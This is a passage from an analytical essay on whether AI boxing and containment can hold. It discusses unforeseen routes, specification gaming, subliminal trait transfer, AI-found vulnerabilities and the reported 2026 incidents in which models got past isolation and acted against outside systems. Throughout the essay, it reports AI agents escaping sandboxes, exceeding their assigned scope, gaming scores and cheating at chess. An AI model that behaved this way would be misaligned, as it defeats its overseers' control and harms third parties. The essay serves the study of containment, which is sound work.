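In item 28 of the MIRI version of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot check all the possibilities a more capable AI examines, because it searches options that they don't. In item 36, he gives the example of showing an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why it works. He argues that human minds are a similar case, because he thinks we understand very little about phenomena such as optical illusions, afterimages, hypnosis and psychosis. He expects a superintelligence to defeat its operators by means they would not understand even while watching.

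The illusions are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. They show that the brain has odd properties nobody would have guessed, but not that anyone could use those properties to make a guard unlock a door. In the persuasion experiments, AI seems to have beaten elite debaters by producing more facts and arguments in the same time, which is impressive but easy to understand.

Inventing the air conditioner took more than intelligence. People in the eleventh century had the same kind of brain as people today, but they lacked the results of centuries of experiments. An AI without a laboratory might similarly be unable to discover new physics, however well it reasoned. But a strategy can rely on knowledge that is new only to the defender, as some of the weapons and tactics in the conquest of Mexico were. Developers train AI systems on far more text than any of them has read, so a system may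 know things its developers don't.

The defender can always refuse a plan she does not understand, but she then loses its benefits, just as an eleventh-century householder who left a cooling machine unbuilt would still have a hot house.

### What happens after a prohibition

Defenders often learn about a route because an AI has used it or is about to, and they then forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why the AI may next choose a nearly identical route.

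In its main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The programmers make it more capable, and it begins planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and introduce a penalty of 100 points for giving anyone heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. They add penalties for the other drugs on the official list of prohibited substances, and it starts thinking about how to develop a drug that is not on the list. They eventually define and forbid all cases where the AI forces a mind-altering drug on somebody. It then considers building a separate machine to do this, and later paying people to do it.

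Some invented scores show why the prohibitions work so badly. Suppose that heroin earns the AI 90 points for happiness, cocaine 88 and jokes 10. The penalty lowers heroin to −10. The best remaining option is cocaine at 88, because the two drugs score well for much the same reason. In general, the AI chooses the option *x* for which

*U*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)

is highest, where *U* is the original score and *P* is the penalty. The programmers keep adding to *P* in the places where they have noticed a problem. The problem comes from *U*, which they leave alone.

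Eventually they also penalise persuading people to take drugs, and the AI goes back to the rubbish. This seems to work for a while. Then the AI becomes capable enough to resist further changes to its goal, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce large amounts of their own opiates. It had kept to the rubbish only because it had not yet found a better option that the penalties did not cover. A developer who closes a channel and sees no further trouble may be in the same position.

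Arbital gives three conditions for this pattern. The AI must select options by their results, so that whatever made the forbidden option attractive also makes similar options attractive. The programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want. The domain must also be rich enough that they cannot be sure they have described every similar option. If they forbid a noughts-and-crosses program to play in the centre, they can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is almost as good, but no one can check all the ways of making a human brain happy.

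People sometimes behave like this too. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often replace it with one that only just complies with the new law.

In the comments on the article, Paul Christiano objected that sensible developers would never build an AI that maximises an explicit goal, with penalties for the bad solutions found so far, because that approach looked "totally doomed" to him. Yudkowsky replied that the problem might return in the designs Christiano preferred, if they too ended up choosing the best option from a rich domain.

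Christiano's objection is good against the happiness example, because developers of modern AI don't write down a formula for happiness and subtract points from it. The objection is weaker against the argument about boxes, because a person who relies on closing known channels is using this method, whatever the AI's design. She blocks particular routes and leaves the AI's reasons for seeking a route unchanged.

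Arbital recommends keeping an AI within a set of approved strategies instead of forbidding bad ones from an ever-growing set. With a list of permitted actions, any option nobody thought of is forbidden by default. But the developers must be able to enforce the list on everything the system does, including effects they never thought of as actions.

### How the chances add up

A defender might accept that she has missed some routes and hope that each one is unlikely to work. Suppose an AI has *n* unlisted routes, each of which works with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one works is

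1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an adversary has 30 independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. If the defender finds and closes ten of them, the chance falls to 64 per cent, and if the defender closes 20, it falls to 40 per cent.

These figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, since a defender cannot count the routes she has not found. They only illustrate how several small chances can add up to a large one, and how much the total depends on the AI's ability. If a more capable AI has a 10 per cent chance with each route, its total chance is 96 per cent with 30 routes and 88 per cent with 20. Halving the chance of every route from 5 to 2.5 per cent lowers the total for 30 routes from 79 to 53 per cent, which is better than closing ten routes completely.

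The calculation assumes that the AI can try every route. If people detect its first failed attempt and shut the AI down, it gets only one try, with a 5 per cent chance of success.

The assumption that the routes are independent matters just as much. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is capable enough for each route to work half the time, and that otherwise no route works. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance of working overall, but the routes now tend to succeed or fail together, so the probability that at least one works is only about 10 per cent.

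Assuming independence may therefore make the defender's position look worse than it is. However, closing ten of the 30 routes would now be almost useless, because an AI that could use half the routes would nearly always succeed with one of the remaining 20. The total would stay at about 10 per cent. The defender would do better to find out how capable the AI is before she relies on the box.

### A defender who repairs the weakest link

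Defenders of ordinary computer systems wait for attacks and repair the weaknesses the attackers used, rather than trying to find every weakness in advance. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) gives reasons to think this is often sensible.

When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops declined as they had expected. But fraud rose sharply at foreign cash machines, which lacked the new protection, and in purchases made without the card present. The banks had not foreseen how quickly thieves would adapt. Many banks then introduced PIN readers for online payments too.

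In the model, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 threats, each of which she can pay to block. In each round, the attacker uses the unblocked threat that is cheapest for him, if the attack is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker knows exactly what each attack costs him, but the defender has only estimates, so she may block the wrong threats. Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must choose all her defences at the start with one who can add more after each round.

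| Defender's uncertainty | Single choice: threats blocked | Single choice: rounds with an attack | Repeated choices: threats blocked at the start | Repeated choices: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender with no uncertainty blocks the 11 cheapest attacks, and the rest are not worth the attacker's trouble. If she is very uncertain and can choose only once, she does best to spend nothing, because she would probably waste the money. If she can choose repeatedly, she blocks a few threats and learns from the attacker which others matter. At an uncertainty of 1, waiting allows more attacks but raises the return on her security spending from 31.2 to 52.8 per cent. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches in the news may be side effects of a smart strategy.

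This strategy suits a defender who can tolerate losing a fortieth of her asset to learn something, but it suits a developer much less well if the first successful attack might be catastrophic or a misaligned AI might conceal it. The developer would then be closer to the defender with a single choice, who is attacked in every round when uncertainty is high.

The developer is in one respect worse off than she is, because he can't block a threat he has never heard of, even if he has plenty of money. She has a complete list of the 25 threats and lacks only the attacker's costs.

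A developer can reduce his uncertainty before he releases the system. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds this possibility to the model by treating secure engineering as an investment that helps the defender learn about her weaknesses and makes attacks more expensive. In the table, this work moves her up a row or two before the first attack. It is more valuable to an AI developer than to a bank because the developer may not get a second chance.

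### Limits that hold against any adversary

Even a highly capable AI could not do everything. People understand some domains well enough to say what no adversary will achieve in them. For example, no intelligence can turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, because chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave nuclei unchanged. Yampolskiy quotes this as one of the two usual arguments against unpredictability. The other is that if physics allowed faster-than-light travel, some older alien civilisation would probably have used it to spread, and we might expect to see signs of it. We see none, which is weak evidence that even the most capable agents face limits.

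A superior player can also lose from a bad enough position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in less than a day, could probably beat all the world's grandmasters working together. But with only its king and three pawns against a full set of pieces, it would lose to an ordinary club player.

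People who think boxes will fail can accept these limits, because a limit usually rules out one way of reaching a goal and leaves others open. Someone who can't make gold by mixing substances can still buy it. Limits also hold only under certain conditions. If a medieval alchemist had somehow proved that no mixture of substances could make gold, he would not have known that his proof left out particle accelerators. Physicists have since used them to make tiny amounts of gold from lead, in collisions that change the nuclei.

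To secure a box, a limit has to cover every alternative the AI might try. Conservation of energy does this for some purposes, because no machine can run without power. The chess example suggests another approach, which is to give the AI so little to work with that its skill hardly matters, though this also makes the AI less useful.

### Whether anyone could refute "it will find a way"

Another objection is that no evidence could count against the argument. Whatever safeguard a defender names, her opponent can reply that a superintelligence would find a way round it, and that nobody could be expected to know how. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complains about this kind of reasoning in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017).

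Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would see it play films, take photographs and do arithmetic, but could not explain how. He would also not know its limits, and might suppose that it would work forever, as a prism does, or that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks argues that people treat future AI the same way. Although "nothing in the universe is without limit," he says, they imagine AI's power as unlimited because they know nothing about its properties, and then no one can prove them wrong.

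In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a reader would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence for its claim, but that this one is not.

On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* in effect replies that Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but could easily predict that it would beat them. This kind of prediction could be proved wrong, since anyone can play the program and see who wins.

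The comparison with Stockfish is helpful but incomplete. People are confident about Stockfish because they have watched it and similar programs win many games, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence try to leave a box. Experiments with weaker systems can test part of the claim by showing whether AI finds routes its developers did not list, and whether it does so more often as it improves. They cannot establish what a far more capable system would do. The prediction that a box will hold a superintelligence is equally hard to test in advance.

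The objection is stronger against the forecast that the AI "will find a way" than against the five steps. People who make that forecast with great confidence need more than an analogy to support it. The five steps require only that nobody can show the list of channels to be complete. A critic could refute this by producing a list and a convincing demonstration that nothing is missing from it.

Brooks's example can also support the other side, because it shows how a defender who does not understand a system can overlook a power it has while also crediting it with powers it lacks. Suppose Newton had to stop the phone from passing messages to anyone outside the chapel. He would probably lock the door and post a guard, but he did not know about radio, so he could not have known that he had left it open. He would also have believed the phone could do things it could not, such as make gold.

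### What foresight is worth in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that greater intelligence would give an AI as much of an advantage as people fear. They accept that AI may come to process information far better than any human, but they argue that this advantage shrinks as plans get longer, because the world is chaotic and small errors grow until they make the forecast useless.

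If the error in a weather forecast starts at *e*, doubles every day, and makes the forecast worthless when it reaches *L*, the forecast is useful for log₂(*L*/*e*) days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately therefore adds only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes the general objection that beyond a certain point extra intelligence is of limited benefit, because nobody can predict the environment well enough to use it.

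Barak and Edelman argue that if long-term strategy rewarded sheer cognitive power, the chief executives of large companies would come from the very top of the distribution. They find some support for their view in data on Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI engineers to be much more useful than AI chief executives.

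The Swedish scores are weak evidence about AI because they compare people within a narrow human range, and because a company may choose its chief executive for experience, contacts or charm, some of which an AI might also acquire. The point about chaos is stronger, and it counts against stories in which a boxed AI says one sentence and sets off a chain of events that, twenty years later, ends exactly as it planned.

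But escaping confinement need not take twenty years. Finding a flaw in a computer system is a short task with quick feedback, and Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking and engineering. Once outside, an AI could respond to events as they happened, without a complete plan, and collect money and computing power that would be useful however things turned out. Small advantages in foresight can matter too, just as a general may win a battle because he can forecast the weather one day further ahead than his enemy.

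A reader of the essay added that the AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every long-term strategy fails. Chaos does not help them show this, because it limits the defender's foresight as well as the AI's, and she is the one who must be sure that what she lets out will not lead to harm.

Their best argument is that a misaligned AI would face humans with capable AI tools of their own, which could search for weaknesses and help to prove software secure. This could greatly reduce the gap in ability that step 4 assumes. It would work only as long as the tools reported everything they found, so the defenders would need good reason to believe that these tools were not misaligned as well.

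## Unforeseen routes found in experiments and by AI systems

Some of the oldest evidence that existing systems find routes their designers overlooked comes from search programs that had no goals and did not understand what they were doing.

### Circuits that nobody designed

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex began to produce electronic circuits by artificial evolution. The computer needs no information about how electronics work. It starts with random designs, sets up each one in real hardware and scores its performance. It then keeps the best designs, copies them with small random changes, and repeats the process for thousands of generations.

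Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used this method on a programmable chip, whose small logic cells a computer can connect in many ways. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. This is easy with a clock, but he allowed only 100 cells, with no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, far too fast to time the tones, and many people thought the task was impossible. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones perfectly.

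Thompson then froze the cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. The circuit needed only 32 of them, and some of these had no path of connections to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet the circuit worked very badly when he froze that cell. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

The chip's designers had meant the cells to influence one another through their wires, using only the values 0 and 1. An engineer who listed the possible routes from the wiring diagram would have left out the unconnected cells, even though they affected how the physical chip behaved.

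*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of switches to connect them. Ten of his 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

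Layzell had rewarded any strong output, even noise, because evolution made no progress otherwise. He had not accounted for a suitable signal already in the air. Other circuits depended on their surroundings in ways just as hard to foresee. Some used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of the circuit, and failed when somebody unplugged it. Others stopped oscillating when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

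Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution may exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". They add that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because whoever writes a simulation decides in advance which parts of the environment can affect the circuit. Similarly, a developer who tests a box in simulation can discover new uses of the routes she included, but not a route she left out.

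These experiments support step 3 of the argument, that nobody can show a list of unintended channels to be complete, because competent engineers missed physical routes in very small circuits. They are weaker evidence that an AI could use such routes to get out. The radio signals travelled into the circuit, and nothing outside responded to it. Evolution also had a score that rewarded every small improvement. Earlier experiments in which Thompson scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed. An AI that understood electronics might need fewer attempts, but it would still need a way to tell whether an attempt had worked.

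### Loopholes in scores and simulators

Researchers who use artificial evolution have many stories of this kind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 of them, selected from 90 submissions. Most, including these five, took place entirely in software.

| Task | What evolution produced | What the researchers had assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Move quickly over simulated ground | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | A fast creature would have to walk or crawl |
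| Repair a program that sorts numbers | A program that always returned an empty list | The answer would contain the numbers |
| Match the answers stored in a file | A program that deleted the file | The file would still exist when scoring began |
| Brake an aircraft landing on a ship | A force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero | The simulator would calculate every force correctly |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an endless board | Moves so distant that opposing programs ran out of memory | Programs would win or lose by the rules |

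The five-in-a-row program resembles Arbital's imagined noughts-and-crosses player, which wins by doing something outside the formal game. But the five-in-a-row program did not need to know that its opponents had memory. Evolution kept the distant moves because the programs that made them won.

In some of the stories, researchers ruled out an unwanted solution and evolution produced another. Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some grew into towers and stood still. He changed the score to the height of whichever block had started lowest, and got creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. Punch and some physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists ruled this out, the next results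 violated a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Ofria's experiment is closer to the problem of testing an AI. He was studying small programs that copied themselves, and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again, because the surviving programs did not copy when given the inputs he used in the test. He switched the test to the random inputs the programs normally received, but programs that used their speed-enhancing abilities only some of the time could still pass by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent while the experiment ran.

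Ofria's test removed the fast copiers it could detect and left those it could not, although none of these programs intended to deceive him. Developers who repeatedly test AI systems and discard those that misbehave could likewise be left with systems whose misbehavior the tests do not detect, even if no system planned this.

However, Ofria and many of the other researchers did succeed in the end. Lehman and colleagues report that people in the program-repair projects eventually stopped the cheating by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. They were correcting a blind search that became no more capable from one repair to the next. The collection also cannot show how often such surprises happen, because its editors chose the best stories.

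Only some of the five cases in the table involved unknown channels. The simulator's arithmetic error and the opponents' use of memory were faults that nobody had noticed. But the researchers had allowed an empty list as an output and forgotten to penalise it. Searching for hidden routes would not have helped them there, because they needed a better description of what they wanted.

### Traits hidden in training data

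Even text filtering combined with human review can miss a channel. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a model, the teacher, to love wolves, and then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, which has never seen the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is. In one series of tests, the share of replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent before training to 50.4 per cent after.

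Cloud and colleagues explained this by the fact that the student and the teacher start as the same model. A simplified version of their reasoning treats a model as a long list of adjustable numbers, its settings. Suppose that becoming fond of wolves has changed the teacher's settings by a small amount Δ. On any text *x*, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*(*x*)Δ, where *J*(*x*) records how strongly each setting affects the output. If training penalises the squared difference between the two outputs, one small step towards the teacher changes the student's settings by

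δ = η *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore

Δ · δ = η |*J*(*x*)Δ|²

which is never negative, because it is a square multiplied by a positive number. A small step towards the teacher's output on any subject therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher overall, and it usually moves it closer. The formula does not determine how much of the trait arrives. It also fails if the student began as a different model, since the difference between the two is then no longer a small Δ.

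Experiments mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two different models. For example, after one model trained on numbers generated by a cat-preferring version of the other, it chose cats 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent before.

However, transfer does not seem to require the teacher and student to share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used smaller models and many more training runs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students became more likely to name the target animal than any student in the comparison group. In half of those cases, the probability rose by at least 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting settings and had seen their original training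 data in a different order, 19 per cent of students did so, and the typical rise among them was 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between models with different designs. A developer who trains only on the output of unrelated models would therefore weaken the channel considerably but not close it.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a common shortcut in which developers train a small addition to the model instead of all its settings. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also weakened when they questioned the student without the opening instruction used in its training, and the figure for wolves in the series above fell to 12.9 per cent. However, Tang and colleagues observed transfer in models they had trained in full. Nief and colleagues may be right that the channel is unstable,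 but developers could not rely on that without knowing when it works.

Researchers have made some progress in explaining how the numbers carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. Hiding those positions from the student mostly prevents the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared. In one family of models, this preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. Part of the signal was therefore a statistical pattern that anyone could have measured, but a filter that looks for mentions of animals would not detect it.

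The channel can carry skills and behaviours as well as a taste for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters accurately, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. They trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences did this for 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never for prompts with men's names. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, against 10.9 per cent for the original model. This student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text, which contain more information than the text alone.

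A teacher model may not have to write anything to pass a preference to a student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), the student produced lists of numbers or invented words, and a second model, the judge, only scored them. The judge's preference for an animal reached the student in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The effects were small, and an average one would change the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7 per cent. Kim and Choi detected no effect when the judge came from a different family of models.

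The people who filtered the data believed they had removed the trait, so this is a real case of an unknown channel inside a known one. The channel needs a receiving model, which an isolated AI may not have. Developers would supply one if they used the AI's answers to train its successor, which may well be built from the same starting model. No model in these experiments used the channel on purpose. The researchers gave the teacher its trait, and the trait reached the student as a side effect of ordinary training.

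### The flaws that AI found in 2026

The experiments on evolved circuits and subliminal learning show that unlisted routes exist even when no capable adversary is looking for them. The evidence from 2026 is about AI systems that search for them deliberately, usually because people have asked them to look for weaknesses in software.

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the number of published software flaws was more than 46 per cent above a specialist forecasting team's prediction. The Next Web reports that publications had grown by 45 per cent on the previous six months. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, which draws on data from the security firm VulnCheck, reports that the 2026 total passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

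Microsoft's monthly security fixes show the same rise. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company fixed 1,413 flaws in October. In all of 2020, its previous record year, it fixed 1,261. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times that of a normal month. Microsoft attributes the volume to large language models.

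The totals need careful reading, because APNIC attributes part of the rise to changes in how people report flaws, and many of the flaws are minor. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified only 1,061 that people had found with AI tools, although by November the firm credited AI with most of the surge. Attackers had exploited about 1.4 per cent of all the flaws published in the first half of the year. The figures are still evidence against assuming that a system is secure because no one has reported flaws in it. Many of these flaws were in products that people had long used and inspected, and were found when a more capable searcher examined them.

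A defender might hope that so many repairs leave few flaws to find. She can make a rough estimate by comparing two independent searches. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the total is about

*N* = *ab*/*m*

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 20 of these are the same. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so its 80 are probably about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 400. The two teams together have found 160, so about 240 remain undiscovered. But this estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. It is too low when some flaws are hard for both teams to find, and it leaves out any flaw that only a much more capable searcher could find.

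### Tests with no planted flaw

In many tests of hacking ability, the examiners plant a weakness, so success shows only that a model can find a route people already know. The security company Irregular built a test without a planted weakness. It gives a model current, ordinary software and hardware and a goal, such as gaining access it should not have. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on the same 226 tasks.

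| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks solved | 34 | 86 |

The newer model must have solved at least 52 tasks that the older one failed. Some of its solutions used previously unreported flaws, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. This is close to a direct test of step 4, that a more capable adversary searches where the defender has not looked, because both models faced the same targets and the more capable one found more ways in. Concluding from Sol's failures that those targets were secure would have been wrong for dozens of them.

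Astra still failed most of the Medium and Hard tasks, neither model solved an Elite task, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In a separate set of exercises on avoiding detection, the newer model scored 52 per cent and the older one 51, so its greater skill at finding routes did not make it much better at using them unnoticed. This matters to a defender who can shut an AI down after its first failed attempt.

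The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests them on simulated company networks. Its report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes a network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

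However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no staff or software responding to the attack. The models also started with more access than AISI had intended, because of an error in the setup. It is unclear how much that error helped, so the result is poor evidence that they would have found a way in from outside. It is better evidence of how quickly the models are improving, since Sol failed on the same network. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which most attackers could afford.

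### Weaknesses in cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

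Software flaws often result from haste, and a more careful programmer might have avoided them. But people trust the algorithms behind internet security only after specialists have spent years trying to break them. That scrutiny is the main reason to trust them, since mathematicians have not proved that most of them are secure. If two AI companies found something that all those specialists had missed, long expert inspection is weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, at least against searchers of this kind.

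The finding is also a fairly good example of a strategy that depends on facts the defender doesn't know. Nobody could have listed these weaknesses as channels, because nobody knew the mathematics. A box that relies on encryption, such as the one Christiano proposed in 2010, can be no more secure than its cipher.

But the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which is widely used in online finance. Until the methods are public, outsiders cannot judge how close the weaknesses come to a practical attack. The announcement shows that experts can overlook a weakness in a trusted safeguard, but not how many other safeguards have one.

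### The incidents of July 2026

In the tests described so far, people had asked the models to break into something. In two incidents in July 2026, models went beyond their assigned targets.

OpenAI was testing several models on computers it thought it had isolated from the internet. The models got past the isolation and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" about highly capable agents without proper safeguards.

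AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access deliberately left open. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

The two incidents illustrate different problems. The OpenAI incident shows the problem of unknown channels. OpenAI had tested the isolation and thought the route was closed, but the models combined flaws that nobody had known about in software that OpenAI had left within their reach. The AISI incident, like the example of Alice and the battery recipe, is a case of the useful channel. AISI had opened an internet connection so that agents could download tools, and it stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agents ran. It fully understood the channel but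 was mistaken about what the models would do with it.

Some OpenAI staff had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who dealt with a related problem in early July did not understand how much this mattered. Someone in an organisation can know about a channel that is missing from the defenders' list. Better procedures could reduce such failures of communication without any advance in computer security.

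Both organisations had also reduced the protection around the models, as evaluators often do to measure what a model can do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it puts around the model in ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times less likely. Its late-August monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI had by then improved that monitoring with hindsight from the investigation. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. OpenAI's models were working on very hard tasks, some of which may have had no solution.

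The evidence does not rule out that both incidents were due to careless testing and that a properly built box would have held, since neither organisation was trying to build the strictest box it could. But the faulty instructions do not explain everything that happened at AISI, where agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Part of the carelessness was misjudging what the models could or would do. AISI had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. When an adversary improves every few months, a defender who updates her assumptions once a year can expect to make this mistake.

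The incidents are weaker evidence about motives. The agents were mostly trying to complete their assigned tasks by means their developers would have rejected, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part. There is no sign that the agents wanted to escape for its own sake. The agents were also easier to catch than a patient adversary would be. Investigators could read the recorded reasoning of OpenAI's models afterwards, and a security alert at AISI led staff to stop the runs within about an hour.

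These are also only the cases that somebody noticed. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

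## Historical cases of defenders surprised by abler adversaries

AISI does not yet know how many incidents it has missed, and the public knows little about the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026. Older failures are easier to judge because historians can read the records of both sides. For each one we can ask what the defenders had guarded against, what they missed, how long they took to find out, and in what way the adversary was more capable.

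### The inquiries that cleared Enigma

During the Second World War, German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine whose rotors changed the substitution after every letter. Its users assumed an enemy might capture a machine, so they relied on the number of possible settings for security. An army operator placed three of five rotors in some order (60 ways), turned them to a starting position (17,576 ways) and joined ten pairs of letters with cables (about 150 trillion ways). This gave roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, far too many to try.

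The calculation was correct, but an attacker could avoid most of the work. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British centre for reading enemy messages, guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the heading of a weather report. They built machines that tested the guess against each rotor setting without trying every cable arrangement, which left 60 × 17,576 cases, or about a million. Enigma also never enciphered a letter as itself, so the phrase could not be anywhere that one of its letters lined up with the same letter in the message. When a 30-letter guess was laid against the wrong part of a message, the chance that no letter matched was (25/26)³⁰, or 31 per cent, so the codebreakers could reject about two-thirds of the wrong positions by eye.

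Polish mathematicians began reading Enigma around the start of 1933. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER* recounts that in 1939 the Germans discovered evidence of the Polish success, including decrypted messages. They could not learn from the documents or interrogations how the Poles had done it, and they dropped the matter after changing some procedures. In 1943 they found more evidence about the Poles, as well as strong signs that the British and Americans were reading naval Enigma, including a report from a spy in the US Navy Department.

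The German navy investigated its ciphers several times. Ratcliff examined the surviving inquiries in *Search for Security* and found that the investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider rather obvious signs of a break, instead blaming Allied agents and, most of all, Allied radar. Ratcliff writes in *Delusions of Intelligence* that German intelligence experts conducted many internal investigations and certified the ciphers as secure every time. In March 1944, Bletchley Park reported working on more than 100,000 messages, not counting naval Enigma, and according to Ratcliff it solved the keys for over half of them. Many former Enigma users did not learn that the Allies had broken it until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a retired British officer, published *The Ultra Secret*.

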